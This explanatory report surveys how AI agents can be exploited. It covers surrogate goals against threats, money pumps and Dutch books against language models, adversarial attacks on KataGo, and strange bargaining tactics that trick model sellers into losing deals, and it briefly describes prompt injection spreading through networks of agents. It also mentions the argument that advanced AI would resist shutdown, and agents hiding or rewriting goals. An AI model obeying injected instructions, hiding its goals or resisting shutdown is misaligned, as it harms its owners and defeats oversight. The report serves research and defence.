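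Once the agent has a surrogate goal, it also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of the goal can make threats against it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. AI developers could also build in the goal from the start, and a threatener might be able to verify it by simulating the agent. If Alice doesn't believe the agent has the goal, she threatens to run the ads, the agent responds as it would have before, and Bob is no worse off than if he had done nothing.

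Even if Alice believes in the surrogate goal, she may prefer the original target for reasons Bob doesn't know. Suppose the ads would also bring her $30 worth of new customers. Running them would then cost her a net $70, so threatening to run them earns her an average of $212, compared with $200 for threatening to burn $100. Bob could get her to threaten to burn money instead by having his agent treat $65 of burned money like $100 of ads, which would raise her average to 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $65 = $214. But this discount makes threats more profitable for everyone who can use it, so Bob may receive more of them.

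A badly chosen surrogate goal can also attract threats from people who would otherwise have left Bob alone. Suppose another competitor would expect to lose $600 in a lawsuit if he ran the ads. Threatening to run them would earn him 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $700 = −$40 on average, so he doesn't do it. If he can get the same response by threatening to burn $100, he gains $200 on average and Bob loses $240. To leave this competitor's incentives unchanged, the agent would have to treat only a threat to burn $700 like a threat to run the ads. Baumann recommends keeping the attractiveness of threats as close as possible to its original level, but acknowledges that this is hard because costs differ between threateners and change over time.

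Baumann warns that if a surrogate goal makes threats less attractive, threateners could have a reason to punish the agent for adopting it, and they would direct this punishment at the agent's original goals.

A threatener who wants to apply maximum pressure may also threaten both targets at once. Baumann suggests choosing a harmless event that can get worse for the agent without limit, such as the creation of a platinum sphere, which is worse the larger the sphere is. The threatener can then add pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another option, making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original target. The risk is that someone who hasn't heard of the surrogate goal will make an ordinary threat, the agent will refuse when it would previously have given in, and the owner will suffer the real harm.

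Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, raises a further objection. An agent that really cares about the platinum sphere has a reason to protect itself from threats to make one, either by adopting another surrogate goal or by deleting the first. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again, though he is unsure how best to do this. He thinks the problem does not arise for updateless agents.

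### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

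The researchers compared four ways to make a model respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary threats:

- *Simple prompt.* They explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
- *Three steps.* The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one in a separate conversation, then responds to the rewritten threat in a third.
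- *Three steps with a trained translator.* This is the same, except that they train a model on examples of the rewriting step.
- *Fine-tuning.* They train the model to give the responses to threats of burning money that it or another model gave to ordinary threats.

In the three-step methods, the model that decides whether to pay is never shown that the original threat was harmless, so that fact cannot influence its decision.

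For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The score is the average squared difference between these two rates, corrected for sampling error, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

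They also tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. In one, a bush fire was approaching a house full of cash. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect the model's choices in these scenarios.

| Method | Approximate change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
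| Simple prompt, with the model reasoning before it answers | a bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without such reasoning | over 10% |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it nearly matched fine-tuning on threats and had the fewest side effects.

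These results come from models that were already old when the study appeared. The researchers also had to shape the models' ordinary responses to threats. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final prompts therefore included examples of threats to give in to and threats to ignore.

The study shows that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but no threatener had to choose between them, so it doesn't show whether real opponents would switch to the harmless target. The models also had only two options, to give in or not. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real victim of negative ads might respond with positive ads of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

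## Money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off

To run a money pump, a trader only has to know what the agent prefers and make his offers in the right order. Unlike the seller in the Adversarial Offer, he doesn't have to put anything in a box before the agent chooses. A surrogate goal protects an agent's owner from threats, but the trader makes none, and the agent is free to refuse his offers.

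### A pump against cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a professor negotiating with a dean in 1955. The dean has three contracts on his desk:

- Contract A: full professor, $5,000.
- Contract B: associate professor, $5,500.
- Contract C: assistant professor, $6,000.

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference matters more to her than rank. Her preferences are therefore cyclic. She already holds A when the dean starts asking for bribes.

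| The dean's offer | Why she accepts | She now holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C, for $20 | It pays much more | C | $20 |
| Swap C for B, for $20 | A higher rank for slightly less pay | B | $40 |
| Swap B for A, for $20 | A higher rank for slightly less pay | A | $60 |

She has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. She could escape by refusing to pay for anything, but Gustafsson assumes that someone who prefers one thing to another will pay at least a tiny amount to get the one they prefer.

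Ignoring small differences seems reasonable, but it can lead to cyclic preferences. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. A purchasing program that ignores small price differences and responds to large ones could develop cyclic preferences in the same way.

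The dean must know the professor's preferences, be able to supply all three contracts, and control the order in which he offers them. Gustafsson adds that the trader must not know anything about the coming offers that the agent doesn't, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. This condition matters to a philosopher who wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, but an opponent who wants money has no reason to respect it.

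### An agent that looks ahead

The professor treats each offer as if it were the last she will ever get. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could simply look at the whole series of offers before accepting any of them. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards from the end:

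1. At the third offer, she would hold B and would pay to get A.
2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer. Refusing it would leave her with C and $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer would therefore get her C for $20, while refusing it would leave her with A. She accepts.

She pays $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had, and the pump stops. This method, called backward induction, requires her to predict her own later choices. If she only planned to stop at B, without asking whether she would keep to the plan, she would reach B, find that she preferred A, and pay the third bribe after all.

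Philosophers have known for some time that foresight is not a complete defense. *Money Pump with Foresight* appeared in 2000, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, returned to the problem two decades later. In the version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for his money at the start. He announces the following offers, and the talks end as soon as the professor accepts one:

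1. She can pay $20 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.
4. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't. Her payment resembles the fee that a CDT buyer pays on Monday to avoid the boxes on Tuesday.

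The dean can make the loss much larger by announcing more offers. Suppose he will offer, in order, A for $120, B for $100, C for $80, A for $60, B for $40 and C for $20, and that she keeps A if she refuses them all. She would accept the last offer, because she would pay more than $20 to have C instead of A. Knowing this, she would accept the fifth, because B costs only $20 more than the C she would otherwise get. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so she accepts the first and pays $120 for the contract she already has. With 50,001 offers built in the same way, she would pay $1,000,020. Gustafsson describes a similar pump that takes over $1,000,000. It works only if her preferences between the contracts stay the same when the same amount is added to the price of both, and a real professor would not have that much money.

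Gustafsson also considers a pump in which the dean repeats offers that the professor rejects, up to three offers in all. One weakness of this version is that, to decide what to do, the professor has to predict how she would choose after making an irrational choice, and she may have no reason to trust herself to choose rationally then. In the upfront version, the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the talks, so the argument never relies on her staying rational after a mistake.

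However, the upfront version requires her to believe the dean's announcement. If she suspects that he will come back with C after she has accepted B, or that he will drop the later offers once she has refused the first, her reasoning changes and she may keep her $20. He therefore needs some of the credibility that a commitment threat needs.

She might also escape if she minds being exploited. She may prefer A for $20 to B, but prefer B to "A for $20 when I could have had it for nothing". Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would ever count as irrational. He argues that two outcomes differ only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about this one. For the dean, it only matters whether she does care. An agent whose owner has made it hate paying for what it already has would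 be safe from this pump even if that preference is irrational, like Schwarz's agent that is too proud to give in to blackmail.

### Sticking to a plan

The professor could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. *Money Pump with Foresight* acknowledges that a trader cannot exploit a resolute chooser.

At the third offer, the professor has a free choice between A and C, and the dean will make no more offers. She prefers C, but to keep to her plan she has to take A. *Money Pump with Foresight* argues that rationality doesn't require her to keep to it, because rationality applies to individual actions rather than to sequences of them. Gustafsson's arguments rely on a similar principle, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent that follows a policy-selecting decision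 theory rejects this principle, as it does when it leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences also has trouble choosing a plan. Whichever contract the professor aims for, she likes another one better. She can at least rule out paying $20 for A, because A without the payment is better than that, and also better than everything that paying $20 for A beats. All three contracts without a bribe pass this test, so she needs some other way to choose among them, and then has to ignore her preference for one of the others.

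### A pump against incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) calls this a preferential gap and gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent between them would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but many people would find the choice just as hard with the dollar.

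The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such preferences in 1997. Suppose an agent starts with the egg and $100, and cannot compare the album with the egg, with or without the $100.

| Step | The agent gives up | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A-plus: the egg and $100 |
| First trade | A-plus | B: the album |
| Second trade | B | A: the egg alone |

Suppose an agent can't compare an album with an egg, or with the egg plus $100. It could trade the egg and $100 for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but after both it has lost $100 for nothing. The trader has to own the album and know how much money can be added to the egg before the agent prefers it to the album. If $100 were enough, the agent would refuse the first trade.

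This pump is weaker than the dean's because the agent's preferences permit the trades but don't require them. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it can't compare two options, it makes both trades a quarter of the time. It can avoid the loss completely by following a rule that Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg and $100, the rule forbids it to accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg.

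Thornley argues that the rule never forces such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows all the offers in advance, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. An agent with foresight would turn down X only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. If the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, the agent has to take Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because it would then also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X.

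The professor could use the same rule against the dean. After refusing to pay $20 to keep A, she can't take B, which she likes less, and after refusing B, she can't take C. She ends up with A and pays nothing. But she has to refuse C at the last step although she prefers it to A, so for her the rule has the same drawback as resolute choice. The rule avoids this drawback only when the agent has a gap in its preferences where the professor has a cycle.

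Even for an agent with gaps, the rule works less well when the world is unpredictable. Suppose the agent has swapped the egg and $100 for the album, and a burst pipe then ruins half the photographs, so that it would now rather have the egg. The damaged album and the egg alone are both worse than the egg and $100 it gave up, so the rule forbids both, and the agent can't choose without an exception. The rule also requires the agent to remember reliably everything it has turned down. A trader could get around it by dealing with two copies of a program that share their owner's property but keep separate records. One copy would swap the egg and $100 for the album, and the other, which had never turned anything down, would swap the album for the egg.

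A stronger version of the pump adds a principle of caution meant to compel the agent's choices. Under this principle, an agent should avoid any later choice that could leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. Critics find the principle unconvincing because an agent can enter such a choice and then choose well.

This dispute matters because of what people infer from it. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

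- *Completeness.* Its preferences have no gaps.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when that chance is low enough.

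Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will satisfy these conditions because others could exploit them if they did not. They often add that such systems would seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley replies that no theorem shows that agents who violate the conditions can be exploited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve exploitation, and money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that may be false, such as the assumption that an agent with gaps will not follow a rule like the one above. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

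### Would advanced AI systems be immune?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, comes to a similar conclusion for different reasons. He finds the gap in the argument at continuity rather than completeness. In a footnote, he says he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to model how an advanced AI would behave, though he doesn't pursue the point.

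Suppose an agent violates continuity by refusing to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, in exchange for something it wants. It will pay a penny to reduce the risk to zero, whether the risk starts at 10%, 1% or 0.01%. This looks strange, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that opponents could easily exploit such an agent. Someone might promise it an infinitely good result in return for £100, but that person might be lying, so the agent would have to consider whether this was the best use of £100.

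Bales also doubts that developers or market pressure would remove every weakness that a money pump could exploit. He points to company boards, which face fierce competition but often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits them much or because voting has other advantages.

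He thinks full immunity benefits an AI system less than it seems to. A flaw does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, for example, the opponent needs a supply of it. Someone determined to take the agent's money could instead use fraud, threats or a better understanding of the market, all of which can work even against an agent with flawless preferences.

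Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could instead put the effort it takes into improving, say, the system's financial reasoning. Finding the option with the highest expected utility can take an unmanageable amount of computation if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales's last drawback applies to an AI with cyclic preferences that designs its own successor. If it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse.

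Bales concludes that advanced systems will probably resist exploitation best in the situations they are most likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This forecast is plausible but less reassuring when opponents choose the situations. He notes in a footnote that access to an AI's source code might make some forms of exploitation more likely, and that he has not explored how this would change the benefits of immunity to exploitation. Source code would give a trader knowledge of the AI's preferences, which Bales's argument assumes traders will often lack.

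### Dutch books against language models

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) tested whether someone could build a Dutch book against models from their forecasts. This tests the models' probabilities rather than their preferences, which are what a money pump exploits.

Researchers showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall within each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. They asked each question in a separate session so the model couldn't see its other answers. A program then treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by buying and selling bets at those prices.

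In one especially inconsistent case, the model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on a small fall and another on a small rise for a total of 78.33 cents, then sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps about 3.3 cents whatever happens to the stock. Across the three $1 bets, the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

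Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each of which is one stock on one date. The most consistent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they studied in most detail. The average guaranteed profit against it was 0.002067 per unit staked, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar, and the profit was at least 1% on six of the 100 stock-days. For the least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.1994, or about 20 cents per dollar. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency.

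With GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions, so most of the inconsistency was not random, and an opponent could find it once and exploit it again. Irrelevant remarks could make it worse. Telling the model that one's phone battery was at 70% increased the guaranteed profit, and some remarks increased it as much as tenfold. Asking about the returns of two stocks together also made the answers less consistent. However, putting all 14 questions in a single prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency. An owner could therefore protect this model, at least on questions like these, by having it set related prices together.

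### Why models can be intransitive while cycles become rarer

Two studies of models' preferences seem to disagree. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that preference cycles become rarer as models get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then estimated how often a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle. The figure was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that decided every pair by tossing a coin.

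Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) reported in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models' preferences were significantly intransitive. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders.

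Both findings can hold, partly because the second study used a stricter test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that does so only 75% of the time fails the test, but its choices don't form a cycle, because it still usually chooses A over both B and C, and B over C. Chawla and colleagues also found real cycles. GPT-OSS-20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

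The studies also covered different models. The seven open-weight models have between 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, while the lowest cycle rates in the earlier study came from the largest systems available in early 2025. Statistically significant results can also be small. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the average shortfall beyond what noise would explain was only about 0.02 percentage points. Model size doesn't explain everything, because the same model had a shortfall of almost 9 points on the car dilemmas, close to the roughly 9 points for OLMo 3 7B.

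Chawla and colleagues think a model's choices come from a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent. The choices can still be inconsistent overall, just as the company board's majority can be inconsistent when every member is consistent. In most cases, a mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The researchers have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models, and they note that related errors across comparisons could produce a similar pattern.

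An opponent cares less about the average rate of cycles than about whether he can find one. There are 20,708,500 ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a rate of 1% would leave about 207,000 cycles. He may also be able to guess where to look. DeepSeek-R1 14B was inconsistent about the size of Denver, which came third among the 50 cities in some of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. About 14% of the groups of three cities that included Denver failed the researchers' test, compared with about 6% of all groups in that task.

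### From inconsistent answers to lost money

No trader could take money from a deployed agent in any of these studies. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, and that the "profits" they report measure inconsistency. To earn those profits, a bettor would need an agent that offered to buy and sell every bet at exactly the probabilities it stated, whereas real bookmakers charge a margin. A margin of one cent on each $1 bet, added to the price when GPT-OSS-120B sold and subtracted when it bought, would have wiped out the average profit on about 94 of the 100 stock-days. The same margin would have made little difference to a model that was losing 20 cents per dollar.

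A model's stated preferences may not be enough for an adversary to run a money pump. A model that picks a kayak over a parrot when asked may not pay $20 to trade a parrot for a kayak. It may also detect that it is buying back something it has just sold. The adversary must be able to supply the goods, and the agent's owner may have set a spending limit.

However, a trader may not need a stable cycle. Suppose a model has three equally likely rankings, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and picks one at random for each decision. It then prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. If it pays for every swap it favors, a trader who makes each of the dean's three offers once has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of completing the cycle. If he can repeat each offer until the model accepts, he will eventually complete it, after an average of 4.5 offers. Repetition would work even against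 a model with a single consistent ranking if the model sometimes accepted a bad swap by mistake. A model that used one ranking throughout a conversation would be safe within that conversation, but the trader could start a new conversation for each offer.

The owner can block all of these schemes by keeping a record of the agent's trades and refusing any that would leave it with something worse than it had before. This applies Thornley's rule as an ordinary accounting check, and it works only if the record covers every copy of the agent and every conversation.

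An opponent may find it easier to change how the agent's options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) reports on twelve models that chose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost always transitive, but the models did worse when the researchers changed the presentation. Moving an investment within the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the other two. These changes altered the final choice only when the model was close to indifferent. A seller who controls the list could therefore tip a close decision his way by adding a decoy, and he would need only one trade to profit.

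## Strong AI systems steered into situations they handle badly

Keeping a record of past trades would stop most money pumps, and a sufficiently capable AI system might take such precautions without being told. But under Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis, an agent can be very good at achieving its goals and still have stable weaknesses in its decision-making that lead it to choose badly when an opponent sets up the right situation. If the hypothesis is right, even a system much more intelligent than people could make mistakes that a person could easily spot.

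### Casper's hypothesis

Casper's Achilles heels do little or no harm in ordinary situations, so developers would rarely notice them. His definition also requires that the weakness can enter a system through design or training and that it persists over time.

Casper says that the hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build systems at or above the human level with such weaknesses. This makes it hard to refute, because a single advanced system that avoided every known trap wouldn't show that developers couldn't build vulnerable ones. The hypothesis is also modest, since it doesn't imply that advanced systems *will* have these weaknesses, so anyone worried about steering also needs to know how often strong systems have them unintentionally.

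Some Achilles heels give an opponent no way to make money. Casper counts a choice as a failure if an expected-utility maximizer would have wanted to commit in advance to choosing differently. By this standard, CDT fails in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10, but only if she predicts that it would have paid the $1 after tails. An agent that would pay gains an average of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, whereas a CDT agent would keep its dollar after tails, so it never receives the $10. But the predictor loses money to agents that pay and gains nothing from those that refuse, so she has no financial reason to seek out CDT agents.

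The hypothesis is about decision theory in very advanced systems, but researchers can test a more general version on any system that outperforms people. The general version is that a system can excel in ordinary situations and still do badly in situations an opponent has chosen. The board game Go is a demanding test of this claim because the best programs are far stronger than people, their opponents can only place a stone or pass, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent.

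### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version of KataGo was much stronger than the best human players.

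Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it:

1. They used a fixed copy of KataGo as the opponent. The attacking program could ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the numerical weights inside it.
2. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves against this copy. KataGo had learned by playing against itself.
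3. To plan ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. A beginner would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

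The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker also beat the unprotected version.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
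|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. For most of the game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often lowered that estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

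The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, who would stand no chance against KataGo. It beats KataGo only by steering it into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The flaw also fits Casper's description of a weakness that does little harm in ordinary use. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and to analyze games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

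Once the attacking program had found the trick, a person could learn it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs. The original attacking program, trained only on KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. An opponent who can't copy the system he wants to attack may therefore be able to develop the attack on a different system.

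### Defenses against the Go attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved network, the attacker won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still using rings but in a slightly different form.

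In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type was the source of the problem. They then trained new attackers against all these programs.

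| Defended program | Search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. All the attackers in the table used rings of varying shapes and sizes. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

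The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits against the version that had been through nine rounds, but the same attacker, later in its training, won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against any particular attack also took little computing power. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. But an attacker needs to find only one variation that the training missed. People can handle all the variations once they understand the idea, and a novice can learn the defense easily.

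Because the vision-transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in those games but fails badly on rings. Their explanation would apply to other systems that train mostly on situations they create themselves.

The newest KataGo network in these results dates from May 2024, so they are out of date as a measure of the program's current strength. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports a more recent match under ordinary conditions, in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He had studied the program for months and still wasn't confident he would beat it consistently with that head start. By contrast, the researcher who used the ring attack in 2022 won after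 giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

A similar gap appears in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a program trained specifically to beat them. The experiment included only one training run per defense, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result supports the point that performance against ordinary opponents can hide large differences in how easily someone can exploit an agent.

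KataGo misjudged the position. If it had judged the position correctly, saving its stones would have been the right choice under CDT, EDT and FDT, so the Go programs' mistake has no bearing on the dispute between those theories. The attackers could also practice as often as they liked against a copy that never changed, which may not be possible against a deployed agent. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

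### Odd arguments in a market for coffee beans

An attacker faces a different problem with language models that buy and sell, because they can refuse a bad deal. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) tested whether a buyer could talk them into one anyway.

Huang and colleagues set up a market with one seller and one buyer. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off, and they have five turns to agree on one. They call a seller vulnerable if it accepts less than $4 per bean, since it would have done better to walk away. For example, a seller that gives up all ten beans for $30 loses $10 in value.

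To produce unusual bargaining strategies, the researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes. They had it turn each article into about a dozen strategies, for a total of about 30,000. Many relied on made-up rules, emergencies or technical limits on what the buyer could pay. A buyer run by GPT-5 then used the strategies on sellers run by three different models.

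| Seller | Share of negotiations in which it sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

Without these strategies, GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations with a copy of itself. If it normally sold at a loss 0.5% of the time, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 negotiations would be less than 1%, so the strategies probably made a difference. The models coped well with familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues think the odd strategies worked because safety training concentrates on tricks that would fool people, but they did not test this explanation.

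The paper's claim that the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models" overstates the results for the two larger models. GPT-5 avoided a loss 99.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. Neither was among the newest models by the autumn of 2026. However, the measure misses some successful manipulation. A seller that could have got $7 per bean but accepted $4.10 because of a strange story would not count as vulnerable. An attacker could also try thousands of strategies and keep the few that worked, provided they worked again when reused.

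An AI system that resists one type of attack may not resist another. In the same team's earlier work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, while GPT-4o and some smaller models were highly vulnerable. In a network of agents, however, even agents run by GPT-5 passed on malicious messages. A single message could travel through more than 100 agents and keep circulating for over 12 minutes.

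As in Go, the losses came from poor judgement. A seller that values a bean at $4 should refuse $3 under every decision theory in this report. The sellers did not have to reason about a predictor, and the buyer did not have to forecast what they would do.

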